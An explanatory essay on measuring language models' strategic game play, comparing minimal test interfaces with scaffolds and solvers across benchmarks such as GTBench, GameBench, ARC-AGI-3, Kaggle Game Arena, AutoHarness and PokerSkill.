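# Measuring how well language models play strategic games, with and without scaffolding

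## What is measured when a language model plays a game

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to produce more text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. Researchers test such models on games, including chess, poker, the negotiation game Diplomacy, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and games that nobody had played before the test. The opponents may be other models, older kinds of game program, or people. Researchers usually aim to measure strategic capability, meaning how well a player chooses actions when the result also depends on the other players' choices.

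A language model takes in text or images and puts out text, so to play a game it needs other software to show it the position, read its answer and make the move. That software can also keep notes, check moves, run calculations or fetch expert advice. A model's scaffold, which many researchers call a "harness", is everything that developers put around the model to help it act. Two teams can test the same model on the same game and get different scores because their scaffolds differ, and evaluators disagree about which score they should measure.

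### What makes a game strategic

In a strategic game, a player's best move depends on what the other players will do, and their best moves depend on what they expect the first player to do. Sokoban, a puzzle in which one player pushes boxes around a warehouse, has no opponent, so a good plan keeps working.

Games differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, whatever one player wins the other loses. In a cooperative game, such as the card game Hanabi, the players share a single score. Mixed-motive games, such as Diplomacy, lie in between. In Diplomacy, seven players bargain in private and then all reveal their orders at once. Players need allies, but promises are not binding, so they also need to judge when to drop an ally. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on all three kinds of game.

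Games also differ in what the players can see. In chess, both players can see the whole position, so the game has perfect information. Poker has imperfect information because each player holds cards that the others cannot see.

When players cannot see each other's choices or cards, predictable players are at a disadvantage. Someone who always plays Rock in rock-paper-scissors loses to anyone who notices. Someone who picks Rock, Paper and Scissors at random with equal probability cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and game theorists call such a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium, or just an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, point out that the equilibrium player of rock-paper-scissors cannot win on average either. In more complex games the equilibrium player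 does win, because opponents make errors that worsen their own results.

Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, shows how this works with hidden cards. The deck holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and nobody sees the third card. The first player may check or bet one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet either calls by matching it or folds and loses the chip already in the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

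If the first player bets only with the King, an opponent with the Queen will always fold. So a player who bets Kings must sometimes bluff with the Jack, and the right rate is one bluff for every three bets with the King. An opponent who holds the Queen and faces a bet loses 1 chip by folding. At this bluffing rate, calling wins 2 chips when the bettor has the Jack, one time in four, and loses 2 chips when the bettor has the King, three times in four, for an average loss of 1 chip. The opponent therefore does equally well by calling or folding, as an equilibrium requires. The first player can still choose how often to bluff. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a family of equilibrium strategies with bluffing probabilities anywhere from 0 to 1/3, so a tester would learn little from simply counting bluffs.

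The game slightly favours the second player, who at equilibrium wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand and calls with the Queen a third of the time. If the second player always calls with the Queen instead, a first player who notices can stop bluffing, bet every King, and win 1/18 of a chip per hand rather than lose it. This difference of 1/9 of a chip per hand is the strategy's exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent could win against it than against equilibrium play. But the second player loses nothing extra against an opponent who keeps playing the equilibrium, because calling and folding with the Queen then have the same average result, so a match result can hide a weakness that the opponent doesn't exploit.

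Computers can find strategies with very low exploitability by playing against themselves. In counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a program plays a hand, works out how much better or worse each alternative would have done, and shifts towards the actions that would have done better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a simulation in which an improved version, CFR+, brought exploitability in Kuhn poker below 0.01 within 340 iterations.

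The guarantee against losing holds only for two players with opposed interests. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show how it fails with more players. In this game, several players each pick a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, so players who each compute one separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. For six-player poker, they therefore dropped equilibrium as a goal and tested whether their program beat strong human players. When language models play games with several players, there is usually no unbeatable strategy to compare them with either, so testers can only measure how well they do against particular opponents.

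### One turn of play

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, a set of ten small games for language models, divide the work among a game engine, a "prompt adapter" and the player. A turn of Kuhn poker goes roughly like this:

1. The engine deals the model a King and records that the opponent has passed.
2. The prompt adapter turns this into text: the rules, the model's card, the moves so far and the actions the model may take.
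3. The model writes a reply. It may reason before it answers, up to a limit that the tester sets. This limit is the reasoning budget, and in GTBench it was 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for the whole reply.
4. The adapter looks for an action in the reply, either "Bet" or "Pass", and hands it to the engine, which updates the game and moves on to the opponent.

The model retains nothing between calls, so each prompt has to repeat whatever the model needs to know. A model can also reason correctly and still choose a bad action. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that correctly reasoned that it should fold a weak hand and then raised.

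A minimal interface is software that gives a model only what it needs to play: the rules, the current observation and a way to return an action. A model that plays through one is called a bare model. The tester still has to choose how to present the position. In GTBench, the prompt for the board game Breakthrough includes a drawing of the board, while the prompt for Connect Four gives only two lists of past moves, from which the model has to work out where the pieces are. Testers also need a rule for illegal moves. Yao and colleagues list the legal moves in the prompt and allow up to ten retries, after which the model loses the game.

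### What a scaffold can add

A scaffold can help at any of these steps. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reads the position directly from the game's code and lists the objects with their coordinates, so the model doesn't have to interpret a picture. A memory module stores recent positions and moves and prompts the model to reflect on whether its last move worked.

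The tests used four single-player games, so the results concern acting in a game and not strategy against others. The scaffold had a large effect in some games and none in others. In the matching game Candy Crush, where random play averaged 116.5, OpenAI's o3 scored 106 without the scaffold and 647 with it. Judged only by the first score, o3 would have looked no better at the game than a random player. In the number puzzle 2048, it scored 128 either way. Each o3 score comes from a single run because the model was expensive.

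Other additions change how the model reasons. The simplest is chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step before choosing. A scaffold can also collect several such answers and take a majority vote, or have the model generate and grade several lines of thought. A larger reasoning budget does not always improve results. *RIFT* (2026) tests how well coding agents rebuild simulated worlds, which is not a strategic game. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 20.20 on it at a high reasoning setting but 12.97 at the maximum, because long reasoning in each turn left fewer turns for refinement.

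A more elaborate scaffold adds a search program, which explores possible continuations several moves deep and compares the resulting positions. The program may get these positions from the game engine or have the model predict them. If the model predicts them, any mistakes it makes about the rules carry over into the search. A scaffold can also let the model write and run code, for instance to count the cards that would beat its hand.

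A solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play for one particular game, is the most powerful addition and the hardest to interpret. Dai and colleagues had eight bare models play poker against conventional programs. All eight lost to CFR+ at Leduc hold'em, a small poker variant, by between 8 and 114 chips over 100 games. The smallest of those margins could easily be luck, and the models, which include GPT-4o and o4-mini, are now old. The researchers then trained a model to consult a solver, which returns a recommended action, the chance of winning and the hands the opponent may hold. The combination played far better, but most of its poker skill came from the solver, with the model making the request and writing the explanation.

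### From single-game programs to general models

The strongest game-playing systems before general language models each played one game. Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus, for example, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It started from random play, without any human examples, and used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to compute a rough strategy for the whole game. This took eight days on one 64-core server. During play, it searched for a finer strategy for the current situation. It worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would not reveal its cards.

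Thirteen professionals, who had each won more than $1 million playing poker, took turns playing against the poker program Pluribus, five at a time, over 10,000 hands. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Brown and Sandholm call that a very high win rate in this form of poker. Pluribus doesn't use language and can't play any other game.

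Cicero, which a team at Meta built for Diplomacy, did use a language model, but not to choose its moves. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that self-play alone fails in this game. A program that learns only from copies of itself can settle on habits that human allies find baffling. So they trained a fairly small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, on messages from about 40,000 human games and joined it to a separate planning engine. The engine assumed that each player *i* picks a policy π, a set of probabilities over actions, to maximise

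u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ)

where u is the expected value of the policy given what the others do, τ is a prediction of what a human would do after the same conversation, D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how much that departure counts. From these predictions the engine chose Cicero's own orders. The language model then wrote messages to fit the plan, and a series of filters threw out messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away. In 40 anonymous online games Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

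By 2024 researchers were asking how well general models play games they were not built for. In GTBench, an early test, Duan and colleagues set language models against Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that judges moves by playing out many random continuations. The models lost almost every game in the four types without chance or hidden information, which include tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. In most of the games with chance or hidden information they did about as well as tree search, and GPT-4 beat it at Kuhn poker. The poker result may be less impressive than it seems, because ordinary look-ahead search breaks down when players hide information from each other, as Brown and Sandholm explain. Prompting the models to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, had mixed effects. On a scale from −1 to 1, it raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.00 to 0.02, left GPT-4's at 0.13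 and lowered CodeLlama-34b's from −0.01 to −0.09.

Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) were concerned that models' training data might include strategy advice for familiar games. For *GameBench*, they chose nine less common ones, including the tile game Hive, the word game Codenames and the naval game Sea Battle, and excluded any game for which they knew of a published strategy guide or a forum on how to play better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played without scaffolding and with two added reasoning methods. One was chain-of-thought, a single added sentence telling the model to reason out loud first. The other was Reasoning via Planning (RAP), a tree search to a depth of two in which the model itself predicts the available actions, the other players' moves and the next position. GPT-3.5 refused to make these predictions, so only GPT-4 played with RAP. A player that chose at random served as the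 lower baseline, and a human player represented human strength.

The team combined the results of all nine games into one strength number per player with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for results between pairs:

| Player | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1.76 |
| GPT-4 with chain-of-thought | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 with RAP | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, bare | −0.48 |
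| Random choice | −0.50 |
| GPT-4, bare | −0.89 |

On this scale, the human would beat the best model configuration about five times in six. But the human rating is based on very little data. The player was one of the benchmark's creators, joined by a friend for Codenames, and played as many matches as time allowed. This person did not play the two social deduction games, yet the published table gives a human rating for both.

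GPT-4 without scaffolding ranks below random choice, but this result also depends on which games are included. Costarelli and colleagues attribute it mostly to Sea Battle and say that leaving that game out would change the ranking. But their table shows GPT-4 doing even worse at Air, Land and Sea, a card game in which it scored zero. They suspect that RAP did worse than the single added sentence because errors in the imagined positions accumulated from step to step, or because the search was too shallow, but they tested neither explanation.

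The models tested in both benchmarks are now outdated. Newer models play in larger collections of games and in public competitions such as Kaggle Game Arena, but evaluators still have to decide what scaffolding to give them.

### The measurement problem

Adding one sentence to GPT-4's prompt moved it from last place in GameBench to second, behind only the human. Both ratings are for the same model on the same nine games, and it is not obvious which one measures GPT-4's strategic capability. Newer models often reason before they answer without being told to, so something that counted as scaffolding in 2024 is now part of the model. *RIFT* notes that when each agent runs in its own harness, its score mixes the model's capability with the harness's design.

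Evaluators have responded in three ways. Some keep the interface minimal so that differences in score come from the models as much as possible. Others focus on elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, and test the strongest system they can build around it. A third group treats the score as belonging to the model and scaffold together. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, takes a similar view and describes a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness.

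## The case for testing the model with as little around it as possible

People who build a scaffold for a particular game usually study the game first, then put the facts that matter into the prompt, the tools or the memory. The score therefore depends partly on how well they understood the game. Evaluators who favour a minimal interface want to keep this human contribution out of the score. They also want every model to play under the same conditions, so that no model scores higher just because its team built a better scaffold.

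The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes AI benchmarks, has argued in detail for testing models with as little around them as possible. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of single-player games with no opponent, so scores on it do not measure strategic capability. It is relevant here because the foundation explained why it tested models without scaffolds, faced a serious objection, and then changed how it reports results. Kaggle Game Arena, a Google platform, applies similar rules to strategic games, including chess, Werewolf and poker.

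### ARC Prize's reasons

On each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells it what the actions do or how to win. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%. Later levels have more weight in the total, and a level the model doesn't finish scores zero.

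*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report that introduced the benchmark, describes how a scaffold can raise a score without any improvement in the model. The extreme case is a scaffold whose designer has already seen the games. The ARC Prize Foundation built one that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made, so the model contributes nothing. Official scores therefore come only from games that the foundation keeps private.

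Designers who have not seen the private games can still prepare for games of the same kind by writing general ARC-AGI-3 strategies into the prompt or choosing tools that suit the format. The foundation says this raises ARC-AGI-3 scores without improving performance anywhere else. It does not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for its benchmark.

The foundation compares a model taking the test to a person who walks into its testing centre with no knowledge of the benchmark, no advice on strategy and no tools. People can solve the games under those conditions. The foundation expects the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It writes that such systems "will not need task-specific external handholding".

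The original set-up in March 2026 was therefore plain. Every model got the same five-sentence prompt, which told it that it was playing a game and should try to win, and explained how to submit an action. The last sentence told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so it could leave notes for itself. The foundation supplied no tools, but it could not see whether a company ran its own tools behind its API, the connection through which outsiders use a model. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%.

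The foundation accepts that scaffolds are useful and lists scaffolded systems separately in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Scores there on the public ARC-AGI-3 games run from 5.2% to 100%, and the builders themselves reported most of them. One entry, the foundation's own "Human Intelligence Harness", scores 95.3%. The foundation describes it as having as much human intelligence built in as possible.

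The foundation also expects the best general ideas in scaffolds to be built into later models. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which was first used with GPT-3 and eventually led to OpenAI's o1, which reasons this way unprompted. If this is right, evaluators lose little by leaving scaffolds out, because any addition that helps with many kinds of task will raise the scores of later models.

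ARC Prize's current *Official Testing Policy* keeps most of this approach. ARC Prize tries to test people and AI systems by the same procedure, so that neither gets extra information or strategy. Tools are off by default, and ARC Prize declares any exception. Three outside academics review the method, but not each result. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

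### Why the leaderboard now lists two harnesses

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the test harness was lowering its models' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI's engineers looked through some of its games to find out why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after every action, the harness discarded the private reasoning the model produces before it replies. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

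OpenAI changed the setup to keep the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and to summarise conversations that had grown too long ("compaction") instead of deleting old messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. A model that forgets what a key does has to press it again, and ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule penalises such wasted actions more heavily because it squares efficiency.

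The argument about designers' knowledge does not apply to this result, because neither setting contains information about the games and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. OpenAI has a commercial interest, since it sells the interface it recommends, but ARC Prize's own tests soon supported the same conclusion.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features that a model's developer built for long conversations, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

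| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra nearly solved the benchmark at every setting with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness its score depended heavily on reasoning effort. It did better there with no reasoning than with a little, which ARC Prize does not explain. With private reasoning switched off, Astra may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

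The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. All twelve runs cost more than $10,000, the limit on ARC Prize's spending per run under its testing policy.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under one shared interface. The Provider Adapter harness tests how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

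The foundation has now conceded part of what the critics wanted. In March it wrote that its official leaderboard would not use a harness, but it now publishes scores from software that differs between companies. It has also accepted that its minimal interface left out something that greatly affects a model's score. But it has not accepted scaffolds made for ARC-AGI-3, the main target of its original argument. Retained reasoning and compaction, by contrast, are general features, and the foundation had predicted that good general ideas would end up behind the API.

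The new arrangement makes it easier to mistakenly compare scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

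Among newer models, ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35.00% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05%. It lists GPT-6 beside them at 99.95%, which matches GPT-6's Provider Adapter result, so readers should check which harness produced each of the other scores before ranking the models.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, launched Game Arena with Google DeepMind in August 2025. Models play against one another because the test then gets harder as they improve, according to a post by DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, reproduced in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025). Conventional chess programs would not be useful opponents. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that a specialised engine such as Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a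 doubt".

Google DeepMind's *Game Arena* started with chess, which the models played using only text and no tools. Its published code handles a turn in much the same way as GTBench. By default, it describes the position with a standard one-line code for where the pieces stand, and it can add the moves so far. A small program called a parser then extracts the chosen move from the model's reply. If the move is illegal, the harness can notify the model and prompt it for another.

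In the opening tournament, a model had four attempts to find a legal move and lost the game if all four failed (Pinhata, 2025, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*). Kimi K2 lost all four of its games against OpenAI's o3 this way, none lasting more than eight moves. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the Kaggle chess competition.

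The tournament was a knockout among eight models, held mainly for spectators. The ratings come from a separate competition in which every model plays every other many times and gets an Elo-like rating, which rises with wins and rises more for beating strong opponents. Google had announced more than a hundred matches for each pair, but Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) quotes a later statement in which the organisers gave the number as 40 or more. On the same list, o3 has an estimated human-scale rating of 1686 and Grok 4 has one of 1395.

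On February 2, 2026, Google added Werewolf and poker, two games with hidden information, to Game Arena. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explains what each tests. In Werewolf, the platform's first team game, a majority of villagers tries to identify the hidden werewolves through discussion and voting. It tests whether models can persuade, cooperate, deceive and notice deception. Its leaderboard uses an "equilibrium rating" instead of the Elo-like rating. The poker game is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which bets are capped only by the chips a player has. It tests how models handle risk when they have to guess what the opponent holds.

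Kelly's announcement gives no retry limit for either game. For new games, Kaggle's *Create an LLM Harness* sets a default of two model calls per move, the original and one retry. If the model's move is illegal, the harness shows it that move and prompts it for a legal one. If the harness can't find an answer in the reply, it shows the model the end of that reply and repeats the required format. A model that uses up its attempts can lose the game. The retry limit matters less in Werewolf, where much of the play is talk and few statements can be illegal in the way a chess move can.

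Kaggle also has rules to keep the designer's knowledge out of the prompt. Designers should explain how the game works but "not coach the model on how to play". The prompt can include a rule such as "Capture pieces to win" but not advice such as "control the center early". Designers should not list the legal moves either. Kaggle says that a list encourages the model to pick from it mechanically, and that in some games finding the legal moves is part of the challenge. It allows a list when the model could not work out its options from what it can see.

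In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. Newer models had begun to replace them by March 31, when *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) reported changes in two other games. Gemini 3.1 Pro entered the Four in a Row table in first place with a rating of 676, about 199 points above Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came in second with 585. In heads-up poker, Claude Opus 4.6 entered in second place, winning an average of 31.88 big blinds per 100 hands. These standings predate GPT-6 Astra by five months, so they do not show which current model plays best.

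### Whether a minimal interface is neutral

Critics point out that somebody still has to design the minimal interface, and that the design affects the score. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness can present an ARC-AGI-3 game as images, grids of symbols, summaries of objects or lists of what changed, and that the benchmark does not specify which. Game Arena's code offers similar choices for chess, along with several ways of handling an illegal move. Evaluators who want a simple interface have also made opposite decisions. Kaggle tells designers to leave out the list of legal moves and by default allows one retry, while SPIN-Bench includes the list and allows ten.

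A simple interface can also contain errors. Kaggle's second guide, on reviewing harnesses, takes its examples from real harnesses. One prompt described the board's rows as running from top to bottom when row 1 was at the bottom. Another permitted models to choose cells that the game engine did not allow.

Worse, when some parsers found no clear answer in a reply, they searched the model's reasoning for anything that looked like a move. Models often discuss moves they later reject, so the harness sometimes played a move the model had decided against. In the records of one game, Kaggle counted 7,477 of these substitutions across 74% of the matches. Kaggle now forbids the practice in its guide, although the checklist at the end still lists it as something to include.

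Supporters of minimal interfaces can reply that a shared interface at least treats every model alike, and that outsiders can inspect it. Google publishes the code for Game Arena's harnesses, and ARC Prize publishes its code and replays of the games. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff went through 160 replays and reasoning traces to see where the two models went wrong. This openness makes mistakes easier to find, and OpenAI has said that ARC Prize's analysis inspired its own.

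Equal treatment can still favour some models over others. When a model discusses many alternatives before answering, there are more wrong moves that a faulty parser could extract. A harness that discards reasoning will hurt models trained to rely on retained reasoning, as OpenAI's are, more than models that write everything down. Kaggle's general template passes on a model's earlier moves but not its earlier reasoning. This probably matters little in chess, where the position holds nearly everything a player needs, but a poker player would want to keep its earlier guesses about how the opponent bets.

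ARC Prize's report argues that the presentation format did not hold models back, because one scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game through the same interface, while leaving it at 0.0% on another. This is good evidence that the model could read the grids, but it does not show that the interface gave the model a fair chance to remember what it had learned. Later results from GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra suggest that memory was a large part of the problem.

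ARC Prize defends the Standard harness more with its claim about what a capable system should be able to do. A person who had to play from written notes would learn to write good ones, and Astra did something similar. It invented a compact shorthand for recording objects, rules and unfinished plans, and scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the Standard harness can detect real progress, and it is reasonable to expect a general system to keep good notes. But keeping good notes is a different skill from choosing good moves, and an evaluator cannot tell from a low score under a minimal interface which of the two the model lacked.

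## The case for testing the strongest system that can be built around the model

A model that plays a strategic game poorly on its own may play better with tools, memory and checks. Developers usually add these before anyone relies on the model, so testing it alone can understate what people will be able to do with it. Some evaluators therefore favour elicitation, which here means building the strongest system they can around the model and testing that.

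The argument for testing the strongest system is most convincing when a test is meant to judge risk. Suppose a poker site wants to know whether players could cheat with a language model. Cheats will use a scaffold if it wins them more money, so the site needs to know how well the model plays inside the best scaffold they could build or download. Lin, Dai and colleagues, who built a poker system around a small model, acknowledge that people could misuse advanced poker agents in games for real money.

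If one team gets a model to play at expert level, expert play with that model is possible, even if it did badly in other tests. But if a team fails, another might still succeed with a better scaffold. Every score is therefore a lower bound on what can be achieved with the model, and a score measured without scaffolding can be far below what a good scaffold would make possible.

Nobody can prove that a system is the strongest possible, so evaluators have to settle for the strongest they can build with their time, money and expertise. ARC Prize objects that a scaffolded system's score partly reflects the designer's intelligence. This hardly matters to the poker site, because cheats can use clever designs too. It matters more to someone comparing models, and game-playing systems differ greatly in how much of their skill comes from the model.

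### A model that writes its own move checker

Because illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the Kaggle chess competition, its results there give little idea of how well it chooses among legal moves. A programmer could write a move checker, but would have to write a new one for every game. In AutoHarness, the method that Lou and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, the model writes the checker itself:

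1. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a description of the game and writes two Python functions. One proposes a move, and the other decides whether a given move is legal.
2. The code plays ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps. A run stops as soon as the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
3. The system collects up to five of these failures with their error messages, and the model rewrites the code to fix them. If the checker wrongly approved an illegal move, the model revises both functions. If the checker correctly rejected the move, the model revises only the function that proposed it.
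4. AutoHarness keeps the earlier versions and chooses which one to improve next. It favours versions that make few illegal moves but sometimes tries others, in case a different approach works better.
5. The process ends when all the moves are legal or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess.

During a match, the model still chooses the moves. The code checks each one, and if a move is illegal, the harness prompts the model again with a warning. The checker does not indicate which legal move is best, and nobody had to supply knowledge of a particular game beyond its description. Unlike a bare model, however, the system practised on the game engine beforehand.

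Lou and colleagues applied the method to 145 one- and two-player games from TextArena, a collection of text games. They left out nine games that depend on free conversation, such as Mafia, and removed the list of legal moves from some of the others to make the task harder. The 145 games include nine versions of the number puzzle 2048 and thirteen of Pig Dice, so there are fewer than 145 distinct games.

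The code made only legal moves in fresh test runs of every game, but a few illegal moves still got through in actual play. In the single-player Fifteen Puzzle, for example, 3.4% of the model's moves were illegal with the checker, down from 15.3% without it.

The researchers then ran 40 matches in each of 16 two-player games. With the checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 64.8% of its matches against the same model without it. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, by 56.3% to 38.2%, with the rest drawn. The first result is better evidence of what the checker adds, because both sides used the same model. Pro had no checker, and Lou and colleagues did not test how much it would have gained from one. The prompt may also have disadvantaged the bare models unnecessarily. It instructed them to pick from the valid moves listed in the game information, but the researchers had removed that list from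 some games.

In the extreme version of AutoHarness, the model writes code that chooses every move without calling a language model during the match. Lou and colleagues tested this only on 16 single-player games, so the results don't show how well such programs play against opponents. During training, a program scored 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise 0.5 + 0.5*r*, where *r* is the game's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The finished programs earned an average reward of 0.870. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote them, earned 0.673 when it played directly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned 0.844 with high reasoning effort. The GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640, while the programs cost almost nothing to run.

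The lead over GPT-5.2 comes from large margins in a few games, such as Peg Jump, where the program scored 1.000 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.429. GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in three. Still, testing only Flash's direct play would have badly underestimated what it could achieve in these games. Lou and colleagues did not try the method on two-player games, where they say a program often has to search ahead and reason about its opponent during play.

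### Expert rules for poker

Other scaffolds supply strategy as well as rule checking. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) put language models inside a framework for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that experienced players on the research team had designed. They think models learn a lot of poker theory in training but often apply the wrong part of it or misread the cards. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but described its hand as "complete air with no pair".

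At each decision, ordinary code classifies the situation from the cards, the betting so far, the player's position and the remaining chips. It then looks up the matching advice in a library and gives the model only that part. The library covers 12 situations before the first shared cards appear, about 60 betting sequences afterwards, and 23 classes of hand.

The library also gives each hand an attack budget, which limits how much the model can bet with it, and a defence budget, which limits how much it can call. The remaining attack budget is

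B(h, c) − Σ w(aₜ)

where B(h, c) is the starting budget for hand h in context c, and w(aₜ) is the weight of each earlier bet, which grows with the size of the bet relative to the pot. Suppose the model has paired the highest shared card, holds the best possible side card, and is playing a pot with one raise before the shared cards. Its attack budget starts at 3. A bet of two-thirds of the pot weighs about 0.85, so the hand can support three such bets. A pair with the second-highest shared card starts with a budget of at most 1.8 and can support two.

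The code combines the budgets with other rules to produce a short list of actions for the model, sometimes with only one entry. In a sample hand that Li and colleagues print in full, GPT-5.5 followed a table in the first betting round. In the second round the only listed option was a small bet, and in the third it was a check. The model had a real choice only in the last round, where it could bluff, make a small bet or check. It bluffed with a bet of three-quarters of the pot.

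The test opponent was GTOWizard, a program that plays close to equilibrium. Each model played at least 5,000 hands with the framework. Luck would normally hide differences in skill over so few hands, so the researchers used a correction called AIVAT. It estimates how much lucky or unlucky cards changed the expected result of each hand and subtracts that amount. By their estimate, 5,000 corrected hands are as informative as about 150,000 uncorrected ones. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

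| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Rules with no model | – | −132 ± 19 |

Every player lost to GTOWizard, but the framework cut the models' losses by 49% to 61%. For comparison, Slumbot, a conventional program that won the 2018 computer poker competition, lost 194 per hand to GTOWizard in a separate test. The paper labels its error margins as one standard error in the results table but as 95% confidence intervals in the appendix. If they are standard errors, the improvement for Opus 4.7 could easily be luck. The improvements for the other two models are hard to explain by luck either way.

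The rules with no model lost exactly as much as GPT-5.5 without the rules, and the two together lost less than half as much. So GPT-5.5 and the rules each contributed something that the other did not provide alone. The evidence that the Claude models improved on the rules is weaker, because their leads are smaller and their error margins are wider. Also, the player with no model always took the first action on the list, which may not be the best way to use the rules.

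Li and colleagues have published their code, so anyone who can pay for access to these models can now run a much better poker player than you would expect from testing the models without scaffolding. People who favour elicitation worry about this situation.

### Whose skill the score measures

Li and colleagues call PokerSkill "solver-free" because it does not consult a solver during play. But the players who designed its rules had studied solvers, so some of the solvers' knowledge reaches the model through those rules.

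In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) condensed more than 250 million decisions by a commercial poker solver into short written rules. They gave eight model configurations the rules for a particular hand and tested how closely the models could predict how often the solver would take each action. The distance between the models' answers and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100, and the models identified the solver's most frequent action 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%. However, the method uses the solver's figures for each hand to select the rules the model sees, so the model still depends on the solver for every hand, even though it isn't shown the answer.

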